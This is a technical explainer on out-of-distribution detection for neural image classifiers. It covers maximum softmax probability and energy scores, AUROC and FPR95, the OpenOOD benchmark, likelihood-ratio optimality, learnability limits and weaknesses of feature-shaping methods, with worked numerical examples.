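# Deriving out-of-distribution detection features for neural networks from theory

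## What a detector reads from a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that do not come from the distribution it was trained on. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID). Most research on the task concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Such a network usually has no output for "none of these", so it assigns a class to every picture, often with high confidence. An OOD detector is a second, usually much simpler function that uses numbers from inside the network to accept or reject each input. Depending on the application, a system might pass a rejected input to a person, for example, or return no answer.

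Many of the best-known detectors alter the network's internal values before using them, following rules that researchers found by trial and error. Fewer researchers have tried to derive the alterations from a stated objective and stated assumptions about ID and OOD data.

ImageNet-1K, the standard dataset for large image classifiers, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs. It has a class for sea lions but none for the Galápagos fur seal. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on 91 photographs of the fur seal, which it often mistook for a sea lion. The paper used the network's confidence to detect unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine ImageNet pictures. The detector also accepted all 91 seals. The photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart, since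 a transformer trained on a larger set of classes, including fur seals, named 92% of the seals correctly. The detector did better on some other classes. It wrongly accepted only 8% of bagpipe photographs, and an average of 52% across the 64 unfamiliar classes that Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled.

### From picture to score

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The first, the backbone, turns the picture x into a feature z, which is the vector of activations in the network's penultimate layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, z has 2,048 entries. The second part, the classifier head, is a single linear layer. It multiplies the feature by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, which gives one number, or logit, per class:

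ℓ = Wz + b

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

A detector computes a single number, the score, from the classifier's feature, logits or probabilities and compares it with a threshold. Here, a higher score means "more in-distribution", so the detector accepts inputs at or above the threshold and rejects the rest.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged the score's weakness, reporting that a classifier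 of handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise. This is partly because the exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.67. Raising the first logit to 4 increases it to 0.94.

Yet the score works much better than one would expect from that 91%. Genuine digits mostly received even higher confidence, so a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A detector needs only this ranking, so it can work even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

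Later methods use other parts of the same pipeline. For example, the energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and shaping functions change the entries of z before the head converts them into logits.

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without changing its weights. A post-hoc method can use any activation, recompute the logits from altered activations, and collect statistics over ID images beforehand. The altered values can be used only for the score, while the original logits still determine the predicted class. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists several practical advantages of such methods, which do not depend on a particular model, preserve its performance on ID data, and suit large deployments where retraining would be costly or infeasible. Someone who downloads a network but lacks the data and hardware to retrain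 it can still add a detector.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026) point out in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most post-hoc methods that edit activations still have settings to tune, and that researchers typically tune them using OOD examples.

### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a class that the network does not have, like the fur seal. Under covariate shift, the class is familiar but another property of the picture, such as its style or sharpness, has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system's first image of a bicycle, and covariate shift with images of its usual categories at night.

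Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject inputs that show covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus in the literature and argued for tolerating such inputs, because machine learning aims to generalise beyond its training distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, agree, since a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want to detect both sorts of shift, because a change of style or domain can also make a network's output unpredictable. Both positions seem reasonable, but they require different detectors, since flagging a corrupted photograph is a mistake under the first and correct under the second.

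Existing detectors do not cleanly separate semantic shift from covariate shift. In one example from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), three detectors scored an ImageNet picture as more in-distribution than 99% of a set of OOD images. After a modest covariate shift that changed neither the correct label nor the network's prediction, that figure fell to 84% for the energy score and about 61% for the other two detectors.

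Researchers also divide OOD data by difficulty of detection into near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD data, which hardly resemble them. For a classifier of everyday objects, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and pictures of house numbers are far-OOD.

Zhang and colleagues also formally define a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. This definition concerns inputs together with their labels. The feature may not preserve the separation between the distributions, and for the fur seal much of that separation is apparently lost.

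### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. Suppose that six ID pictures and four OOD pictures receive these scores:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| OOD | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.31 | | |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Six ID pictures and four OOD pictures make 24 pairs. The OOD picture at 0.90 scores below three of the ID pictures, the one at 0.64 scores below five, and the other two score below all six. So 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 pairs are ordered correctly, and the AUROC is 20/24, or 83%, compared with 50% for a score that carries no information.

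FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. With six ID pictures, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.52. Two of the four OOD pictures score at least 0.52, so FPR95 is 50%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the worst-scoring ID inputs. If the last ID picture had scored 0.30 instead of 0.52, AUROC would have fallen to 75%, while FPR95 would have risen to 100%. The effect also occurs in real networks. For two ImageNet networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues show, accepting 95% of ID pictures put the threshold at a maximum softmax probability of 38%, so a seal that the network confidently misclassified would easily be accepted as ID.

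FPR@95 depends on which class counts as positive, so values from papers that use different conventions are not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so the FPR@95 in their benchmark is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Much of the recent evidence comes from OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which fixes the datasets, the networks and the data for tuning. It has four standard settings:

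| ID dataset | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |
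| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-T | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet-1K. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers. NINCO contains the fur seals. For the three smaller settings, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used publicly available trained networks. They tested on 45,000 ImageNet validation pictures and used the other 5,000 for tuning.

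Several older papers chose their settings on the same test samples they used to report results. OpenOOD instead tries each method's candidate settings on separate ID and OOD tuning images, then uses the setting with the best AUROC for the test.

The near/far division on ImageNet is based on how hard each dataset was for existing detectors, so a finding that near-OOD is harder there is partly true by construction. Some pictures are also wrongly labeled as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each of several OOD datasets and found an object from an ImageNet class in 42% of those from SSB-hard and 26% of those from Textures. If such pictures score like ordinary ImageNet pictures, as they should, even a flawless detector can reach an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard.

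A detector tuned on OOD images may learn to recognise the dataset they came from rather than unfamiliar images in general. Testing it on held-out images from the same dataset will not reveal this. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) held out entire datasets instead, and found that recognising the dataset accounted for most of the gain reported for detectors that fit a set of weights to OOD images. Choosing a single constant on a benchmark's designated validation data did not inflate the gain in this way. The source of the OOD data therefore seems to matter more when a method fits more parameters to them.

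### Why rules found by trial are not enough

A common criticism of this field is that a rule that works on one network and dataset may fail on another. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared well-known detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found none inherently better than the others. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) attributed such failures to designing rules by hand for particular architectures and OOD datasets, and found that some of these rules did no better than random guessing on transformers.

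A detection rule that works well on one network can do worse than guessing on another. Guglielmo and Masana tested ASH-S, a rule that discards small activations and enlarges the rest, on two ImageNet networks. Its AUROC was 90% on ResNet-50 but 23% on ViT-B/16, where it usually rated OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. They trace the failure to negative activations, which ResNet-50 does not produce in the layer where the rule is applied. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the failure, and the original rule did not include a step for checking the sign of the activations.

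Detectors still give unexpected results in new settings. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which draws its OOD pictures from ImageNet's validation set, methods that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group among 21 detectors. *MOOD* (2026) applied post-hoc detectors to a regression task, predicting materials' properties, and every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

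Mondal and colleagues hope to write the feature as a function of the assumed distributions, so that a user can see which assumptions a given rule depends on and judge in advance whether they hold. Such a theory would not necessarily produce a rule that works best in every case.

### Two quantities from information theory

To derive a rule, one first has to put a number on how well a feature separates ID from OOD data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the average, over draws from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

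D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal.

Suppose an activation is on for half of all ID pictures but only a tenth of OOD pictures. The divergence of ID from OOD is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9), or about 0.74 bits. In the other direction it is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Because the divergence depends on the order, Mondal and colleagues add the two values, which gives 1.27 bits here.

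Mutual information measures how much one learns about one variable, on average, by observing another. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Let Y be 0 for an ID picture and 1 for an OOD picture, with both equally common. Before the activation is observed, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. The chance that the picture is ID rises from 50% to 83% if the activation is on and falls to 36% if it is off. Averaged over both cases, about 0.85 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information between the activation and Y is about 0.15 bits.

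If only a tenth of all pictures were OOD, the mutual information would drop to about 0.05 bits, but the KL divergences would not change, because they don't depend on how common each kind of picture is. Mutual information with Y can be at most 1 bit here, while KL divergence has no upper limit. For example, if the activation were never on for OOD pictures, the divergence of ID from OOD would be infinite. Maximising KL divergence without a constraint is therefore an ill-posed problem, so Mondal and colleagues add a second term, built from mutual information, to constrain the solution.

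## What the best possible detector would compute, and what limits it

If one knew the distribution of the feature for both ID and OOD pictures, there would be no need to search for a detection rule. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test is best for deciding between two known distributions. Write p₀(z) for the probability density of a feature z among ID pictures and p₁(z) for its density among OOD pictures. The best test uses the likelihood ratio:

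Λ(z) = p₀(z) / p₁(z)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all detectors that accept 95% of ID pictures, the one that accepts z whenever Λ(z) exceeds some threshold t accepts the fewest OOD pictures. The same holds for any other percentage.

To prove this, suppose another detector also accepts 95% of ID pictures. It must reject some features with a ratio above t and accept others with a ratio below t. Both groups must contain the same share of ID pictures, say 1%. The rejected group then contains less than 1%/t of OOD pictures, and the accepted group contains more than 1%/t, so the other detector accepts more OOD pictures overall.

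Since the likelihood ratio is best at every threshold, it also has the highest possible AUROC, as does any strictly increasing function of it. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. The probability that a picture is ID is a strictly increasing function of the likelihood ratio however common OOD pictures are, so their frequency does not change the ranking.

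Another is the logarithm, which is convenient when the activations are independent of one another within each distribution. The densities then multiply, and their logarithms add:

log Λ(z) = Σᵢ log [p₀(zᵢ) / p₁(zᵢ)]

This is an element-wise shaping function followed by a sum. Each activation passes through its own curve, which is the logarithm of its one-dimensional likelihood ratio. If all activations share the same two distributions, a single curve is enough.

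Mondal and colleagues also assume independence, which they call a simplification. In a real network, two activations may both respond to fur, for example, so the sum would count much the same evidence twice. Avoiding the assumption requires estimating the joint density of perhaps 2,048 activations, which is very hard, and p₁ is usually unknown anyway.

### An example with one activation

One of the pairs of distributions that Mondal and colleagues study has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.66 for ID activations, and a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and scale 1 for OOD activations. They chose the Laplace distribution because its tails are heavier than the normal distribution's, so it produces more outliers. For this pair,

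log Λ(z) = 0.19 + |z| − 1.15z²

| Size of activation, \|z\| | ID density | OOD density | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.604 | 0.500 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.44 | 0.484 | 0.322 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 1.03 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.068 | 0.09 | −2.40 |
| 3 | 0.00002 | 0.025 | 0.0008 | −7.14 |

The evidence for ID grows until |z| is about 0.44, because the Laplace density falls quickly from its sharp peak at zero. The evidence for ID then shrinks, and beyond about 1.03 the activation is evidence for OOD. A single activation can favour ID by at most 1.5 to 1, but an activation of 3 favours OOD by more than 1,200 to 1.

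With one activation, even this ideal curve has an AUROC of only 64.5%. The log-ratio averages 0.22 for ID pictures and −1.11 for OOD pictures. The gap of 1.32 is the sum of the two KL divergences, measured here in nats rather than bits. Summing the log-ratios of 100 independent activations would make the gap 100 times as large but the random spread only 10 times as large, so weak evidence from many activations can add up to a good detector.

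### No function of the feature adds information

Let X be the picture and Z its feature, with Y again 0 for ID and 1 for OOD. A shaping function f receives Z and nothing else. According to a standard result, the data-processing inequality,

I(Y; f(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information. Anyone who has Z can compute f(Z), so f(Z) cannot reveal anything about Y that Z does not. Adding random noise does not help either, since the noise is generated without knowledge of Y.

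Clipping is a simple case. It replaces every activation larger than 1 in size with 1 or −1, keeping its sign. In the example, about 13% of ID activations and 37% of OOD activations are that large. After clipping they differ only in sign, so even an activation of 3, which was overwhelming evidence for OOD, now favours it by only 2.8 to 1.

Clipping can still improve a detector. If the score is the size of the activation, the AUROC is only 36.7%, because OOD activations tend to be larger here. Clipping at 1 raises the AUROC to 38.0%, because some pairs that the score had ordered wrongly become ties. Replacing the activation with its log-ratio raises the AUROC to 64.5%.

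If the distributions are known, shaping can help only because the score that follows it is fixed and is not the likelihood ratio. If the score were the likelihood ratio, shaping would leave the detector unchanged or make it worse. The best shape therefore depends on the score as well as on the two distributions.

### Replacing the unknown OOD distribution

ID pictures are available in large numbers, so p₀ can in principle be estimated. A detector can do without p₁ by rejecting features where p₀ is low. In the example, this lowers the AUROC only slightly, from 64.5% to 63.3%.

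But density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. If u = f(z) is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, the density of u is p₀(z)/|f′(z)|, so stretching a region lowers its density. Suppose we replace each activation in the example with its percentile among ID activations. The percentile determines the activation exactly, so no information is lost. But ID percentiles are spread evenly, so every value has the same density and the AUROC falls to 50%. The likelihood ratio is unaffected, because the factor |f′(z)| appears in both densities and cancels.

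*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves much stronger versions of this. For almost any ranking of the points, there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates after which density ranks them that way. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

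They also generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with about one in a thousand white. The white pixels look anomalous to a viewer, but their true density equals that of the black pixels, which are spread over 1,000 times as much of the colour space. A density threshold would instead flag a dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

The argument depends on the premise that, given perfect knowledge, a detector should classify an input the same way in any coordinates. One can object that nobody chooses coordinates to defeat a detector, and that a trained network's features may suit the task better than pixels. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption about the features that perfect knowledge of p₀ does not justify. Le Lan and Dinh also discuss an alternative explanation for the failures of density-based detectors, that the estimated densities are wrong. That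 explanation assumes that ID and OOD data never overlap, which they doubt because even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the two overlap.

Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the density p₀ ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier would if trained to separate ID data from uniform noise. Using p₀ alone therefore still amounts to choosing an OOD distribution, namely uniform noise, which has little in common with photographs of unfamiliar objects.

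The alternative is to collect pictures that stand in for the unknown OOD data. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what several methods that train on such pictures would estimate with unlimited data. A binary ID-versus-OOD classifier and a network with an extra "background" class would both estimate the probability that a picture is ID. Ranking pictures by this probability gives the same order as the likelihood ratio with the training OOD distribution in the denominator. Fine-tuning a network's energy score on OOD pictures also leads to this ranking. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about OOD pictures, combines the probability of being ID with the classifier's confidence in its top class.

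They tested these methods with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the training OOD data. The table gives FPR95 in percent:

| Method | OpenImages | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, maximum softmax probability | 63.7 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| Separate binary classifier | 0.0 | 6.2 | 83.8 |
| Background class, probability of being ID | 0.1 | 2.4 | 72.0 |
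| Outlier Exposure | 3.5 | 9.6 | 54.1 |

The binary classifier is almost perfect on held-out OpenImages pictures but much worse than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100. This would be expected if it had learned the correct ratio for OpenImages, which is a different OOD distribution from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 pictures closely resemble CIFAR-10 pictures in size and style, so a classifier that learned to recognise OpenImages may well treat them as ID. Outlier Exposure is slightly less accurate on OpenImages but does better on CIFAR-100, probably because the classifier's confidence depends less on the choice of training OOD data.

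### Learning from ID pictures alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when an algorithm can learn to reject everything that is not ID, whatever the OOD distribution is. In their framework, the algorithm receives labelled ID examples and no OOD examples, and chooses a classifier from a given family. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the expected error approaches the lowest that any classifier in the family can achieve. This must hold for every combination of ID and OOD distributions in some permitted set.

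If the set contains all combinations, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family. The main obstacle is overlap. When the same picture could come from either distribution, the right decision depends on how often it is OOD, which cannot be learned from ID examples.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility results for both AUROC and error rates, including cases where ID and OOD data never overlap. These results apply to families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly a family can fit data. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning, but not in OOD detection. For fully connected networks and non-overlapping data, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

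Detection is learnable, however, if there are finitely many possible ID distributions and a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best possible error on the ID data and on every permitted OOD distribution. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any algorithm to work universally.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more positive results with a weaker definition of learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between the ID and OOD distributions is not enough, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is learnable if ID and OOD data are always more than some known distance apart. The algorithm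 can accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all ID inputs. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if the distributions do not overlap and their densities are smooth enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have properties like these, although they leave this for future work. This explanation seems more plausible for far-OOD data than for near-OOD data. For example, a fur seal that a network confidently labels a sea lion probably isn't far from the training data in that network's feature space.

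The impossibility results rule out a guarantee that makes no assumptions about OOD data. They concern guarantees over a whole set of OOD distributions, so a detector can still work well on a particular one. They also assume that the algorithm has no OOD examples, whereas researchers tune many post-hoc detectors on OOD validation images.

### What the classifier may already have discarded

The data-processing inequality also applies to the network itself. If the backbone discards information that distinguishes ID from OOD pictures, no post-hoc method that uses only the last feature can recover it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Information Theoretical View for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the training objective causes this loss. Their analysis indicates that training a network to keep what separates the training classes can remove information that OOD detection needs. Their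 remedy adds a term to the training objective, so it cannot be used on a network that someone else has already trained.

Mondal and colleagues see a benefit in the same compression. Images vary in many ways unrelated to whether they are OOD, and a feature that ignores this variation should cause fewer false alarms. The two views are compatible because compression can help a simple score that would otherwise respond to irrelevant differences, even though it cannot help an ideal detector.

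Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one network both to classify CIFAR-10 pictures and to separate ID from OOD pictures, with the two tasks sharing everything but the final layer. The binary classifier's average FPR95 was 19.6%, down from 23.5% when it was trained separately, so features learned for classification seem to help detection. The ordinary class probabilities also became better at detecting OOD pictures, with FPR95 falling from 53.0% to 29.3%, so standard training had apparently left out something useful. But on CIFAR-100 the FPR95 of the class probabilities barely changed, from 67.6% to 67.2%, so how much standard training leaves out may vary a great deal between datasets.

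### When higher scores make the ranking worse

Many methods try to improve an existing score by making ID images look more typical of their class. *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) examines whether this improves AUROC. Its results apply to shaping functions too, because these also turn one score into another.

Call a pair of one ID and one OOD picture corrected if the old score ordered it wrongly and the new one orders it rightly, and spoiled if the reverse happens. If there are no ties,

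change in AUROC = P(corrected) − P(spoiled)

Suppose that, for the ten pictures used earlier to explain AUROC, a new method raises the ID score of 0.88 to 0.92, and the OOD scores of 0.64 and 0.45 to 0.75 and 0.60. The first change corrects one pair, since the ID score is now above the OOD score of 0.90. The other two changes each make one pair wrong, since 0.75 is above the ID score of 0.71 and 0.60 is above the ID score of 0.52. AUROC falls from 20/24 (83%) to 19/24 (79%), even though no ID score went down.

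For small changes, only pairs that are nearly tied can switch order. Let the new score be s(x) + ηr(x), where r(x) is the direction of the change for picture x and η is its size. Let M be the ID score minus the OOD score for a random pair, and U the corresponding difference in r. Wang and Xiao proved that, as η starts to increase from zero, AUROC changes at the rate

p_M(0) × E[U | M = 0]

The first factor is the density of tied pairs, and the second is the average of U among them. The formula requires some regularity conditions, mainly that M and U have a well-behaved joint density. A method can raise ID scores more than OOD scores on average and still reduce AUROC, if among pairs near a tie it raises OOD scores more on average.

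They also proved that no reordering of scores helps for every pair of distributions. If the old score ranks x above y and the new one does not, AUROC would fall from 100% to 50% (for a tie) or 0% (for a reversal) when all ID pictures are x and all OOD pictures are y. A new score that keeps every strict ordering avoids this loss, but it can change AUROC only by breaking ties. Distributions concentrated on single pictures are unrealistic, and a method can still help on the data people care about. But any claim of improvement depends on the distributions, just as the likelihood ratio does.

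For their experiments, Wang and Xiao built a detector that keeps only the direction of each feature and moves a test feature in small steps towards stored training features. The score is the test feature's highest affinity to any class along the way, so it cannot fall as the feature moves. In one version all candidate classes attract the feature together, and in another only the class with the highest affinity does.

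Using validation data from ImageNet-1K, they settled on five steps for the version with a single pulling class. It then improved AUROC on separate ImageNet-1K validation pictures. They applied the same rule, again with five steps, to the validation data of three other benchmarks, each with its own classifier and stored features. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs:

| ID dataset | No movement | Top class pulls | All candidate classes pull |
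|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 71.79 | 72.93 | 65.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.42 | 87.98 | 90.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.26 | 83.84 | 85.38 |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.09 | 87.53 | 86.73 |

AUROC rose by 1.14 points on ImageNet-1K but fell by between 0.42 and 1.43 points on the other three datasets, with a drop in all nine runs. In one CIFAR-10 run, the movement corrected 0.57% of pairs and spoiled 2.17%. The top class did not change in any of the 20,205 paths that Wang and Xiao checked, so features drifting towards the wrong class cannot explain the losses. Someone who chose between the two versions by their ImageNet-1K results would have picked the one that does worse on both CIFAR datasets.

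The losses are modest, and the experiment covers one unusual family of detectors. But it is a fairly clean example of the problem, because Wang and Xiao checked the rule on held-out pictures from the same datasets before transferring it.

A separate experiment tested the formula for small changes. Wang and Xiao moved features slightly away from the centre of their class and looked at the 5% of pairs closest to a tie. The average relative change among these pairs had the same sign as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs had the wrong sign on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where it was positive although mean AUROC fell slightly. The changes in AUROC were tiny, between −0.03 and +0.22 points when averaged by setting, and many runs shared the same pictures, so the evidence is weaker than 14 out of 15 suggests. Computing the average near a tie also requires OOD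 examples, so it can't be used to predict failure on a kind of OOD data that nobody has collected.

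## The energy score and the feature norm

The likelihood ratio requires the OOD distribution, which is usually unknown, so most post-hoc detectors use a number computed from the trained classifier instead. Two common choices are the energy score, which summarises the logits, and the feature norm, which is the length of the feature vector. Most shaping methods change the feature vector and then compute the energy score from the result.

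### From logits to a density

For a picture x and a classifier with K classes, the energy score is

S(x) = log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ(x))

The energy score always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a replacement for the maximum softmax probability. In one example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave nearly the same top probability to a CIFAR-10 picture (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, although average AUROC rose by only one point and AUROC fell on two of the datasets.

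Liu and colleagues justify the score by arguing that it tracks the density of the input. The argument has four steps:

1. A detector should reject inputs where the density of ID data, p(x), is low.
2. A function S(x) can define a density, p(x) = exp(S(x))/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability one.
3. A classifier already contains such a function. Treat exp(ℓᵢ(x)) as the unnormalised joint probability of picture x and class i. Dividing it by the sum over all classes gives exactly the softmax, and the sum itself, exp(S(x)), is the unnormalised probability of x.
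4. Z is the same for every picture, so log p(x) = S(x) − log Z, and ranking pictures by S is the same as ranking them by log-density.

The algebra is correct, but p(x) means the density of the data in step 1 and a density defined by the network from step 2 onwards. Nothing in ordinary training makes these two densities agree.

Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy score but not the training loss. The loss for a picture x with label y is S(x) − ℓ_y(x), the energy score minus the logit for y, so the added number cancels. For example, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give an energy score of 10.0005. Adding 5 to each logit raises the score to 15.0005 but leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged.

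Adding 5 to every logit for every picture would not change the ranking. But the added number can differ between pictures. Adding the same vector v to every row of the weight matrix W raises each logit by v·z, which depends on the feature z. The new network makes the same predictions with the same confidence on every input, yet its energy score can rank pictures quite differently. In the extreme case, subtracting S(x) from every logit turns the logits into log-probabilities. The energy score is then zero for every picture, and the AUROC is 50%.

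In practice, the training procedure settles what the loss leaves open. The gradient of the loss for row i of W is (pᵢ − 1)z if i is the correct class and pᵢz otherwise. These gradients add up to zero across the rows, so ordinary gradient descent never changes the sum of the rows. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, pulls that sum towards zero. If it reaches zero, the average logit m is the same for every picture, and a short calculation gives

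S(x) = m + log K + D(u‖p)

where D(u‖p) is the KL divergence of the uniform distribution over classes from the softmax output. The energy score then contains no information that the softmax probabilities lack. It only uses all of them, where the maximum softmax probability uses one.

Some networks seem to be close to this case. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the energy score with the KL divergence between the softmax output and a uniform prediction. On ImageNet-1K the two had the same AUROC to two decimal places on all four OOD datasets. On CIFAR-10 the average AUROC was 86.7% for the energy score and 90.4% for the divergence, so the equivalence does not hold for every network.

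Further evidence comes from JEM, a network that, unlike an ordinary classifier, is trained to make its energy match the density of the data. For a JEM trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 67% for detecting house numbers with the log-density, and 89% with the same network's softmax score. The energy score of an ordinary classifier reached 91%. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that JEM's log-density is just the energy score plus a constant, and asked why it did so much worse. JEM is hard to train, so its density may be inaccurate. Still, if the energy score worked because it was close to the density, one would expect JEM to do better than an ordinary classifier.

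The density interpretation remains in use. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats the free energy, −S, as a surrogate for −log p(x).

Some newer scores avoid the problem of changing when a constant is added to every logit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes LogitGap, which uses the gap between the largest logit and the others. With logits of 10, 2 and 1, the gaps are 8 and 9, and adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change them.

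### Features that the head cannot tell apart

The energy score also ignores some differences between features. Suppose that an OOD feature equals an ID feature z plus a displacement δ. Its logits are

W(z + δ) + b = (Wz + b) + Wδ

If Wδ = 0, the logits are identical, and so are the energy scores, however long δ is. Such displacements form the null space of W. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) calls this a null space vulnerability. The dimension of the null space is the number of activations minus the rank of W, which cannot exceed the number of classes. A ResNet-18 with 512 activations and 10 classes therefore has at least 502 feature dimensions that don't affect the logits. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K has at least 1,048 out of 2,048. A ViT-B/16 has 768 activations and 1,000 classes, so it may have none.

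Directions outside the null space can also have little effect on the energy. If δ is perpendicular to the null space, the logits change by at least σ‖δ‖ in norm, where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of W. The change is exactly σ‖δ‖ when δ lies along the corresponding right singular vector. When σ is small, two features can be far apart in this direction and have nearly the same energy.

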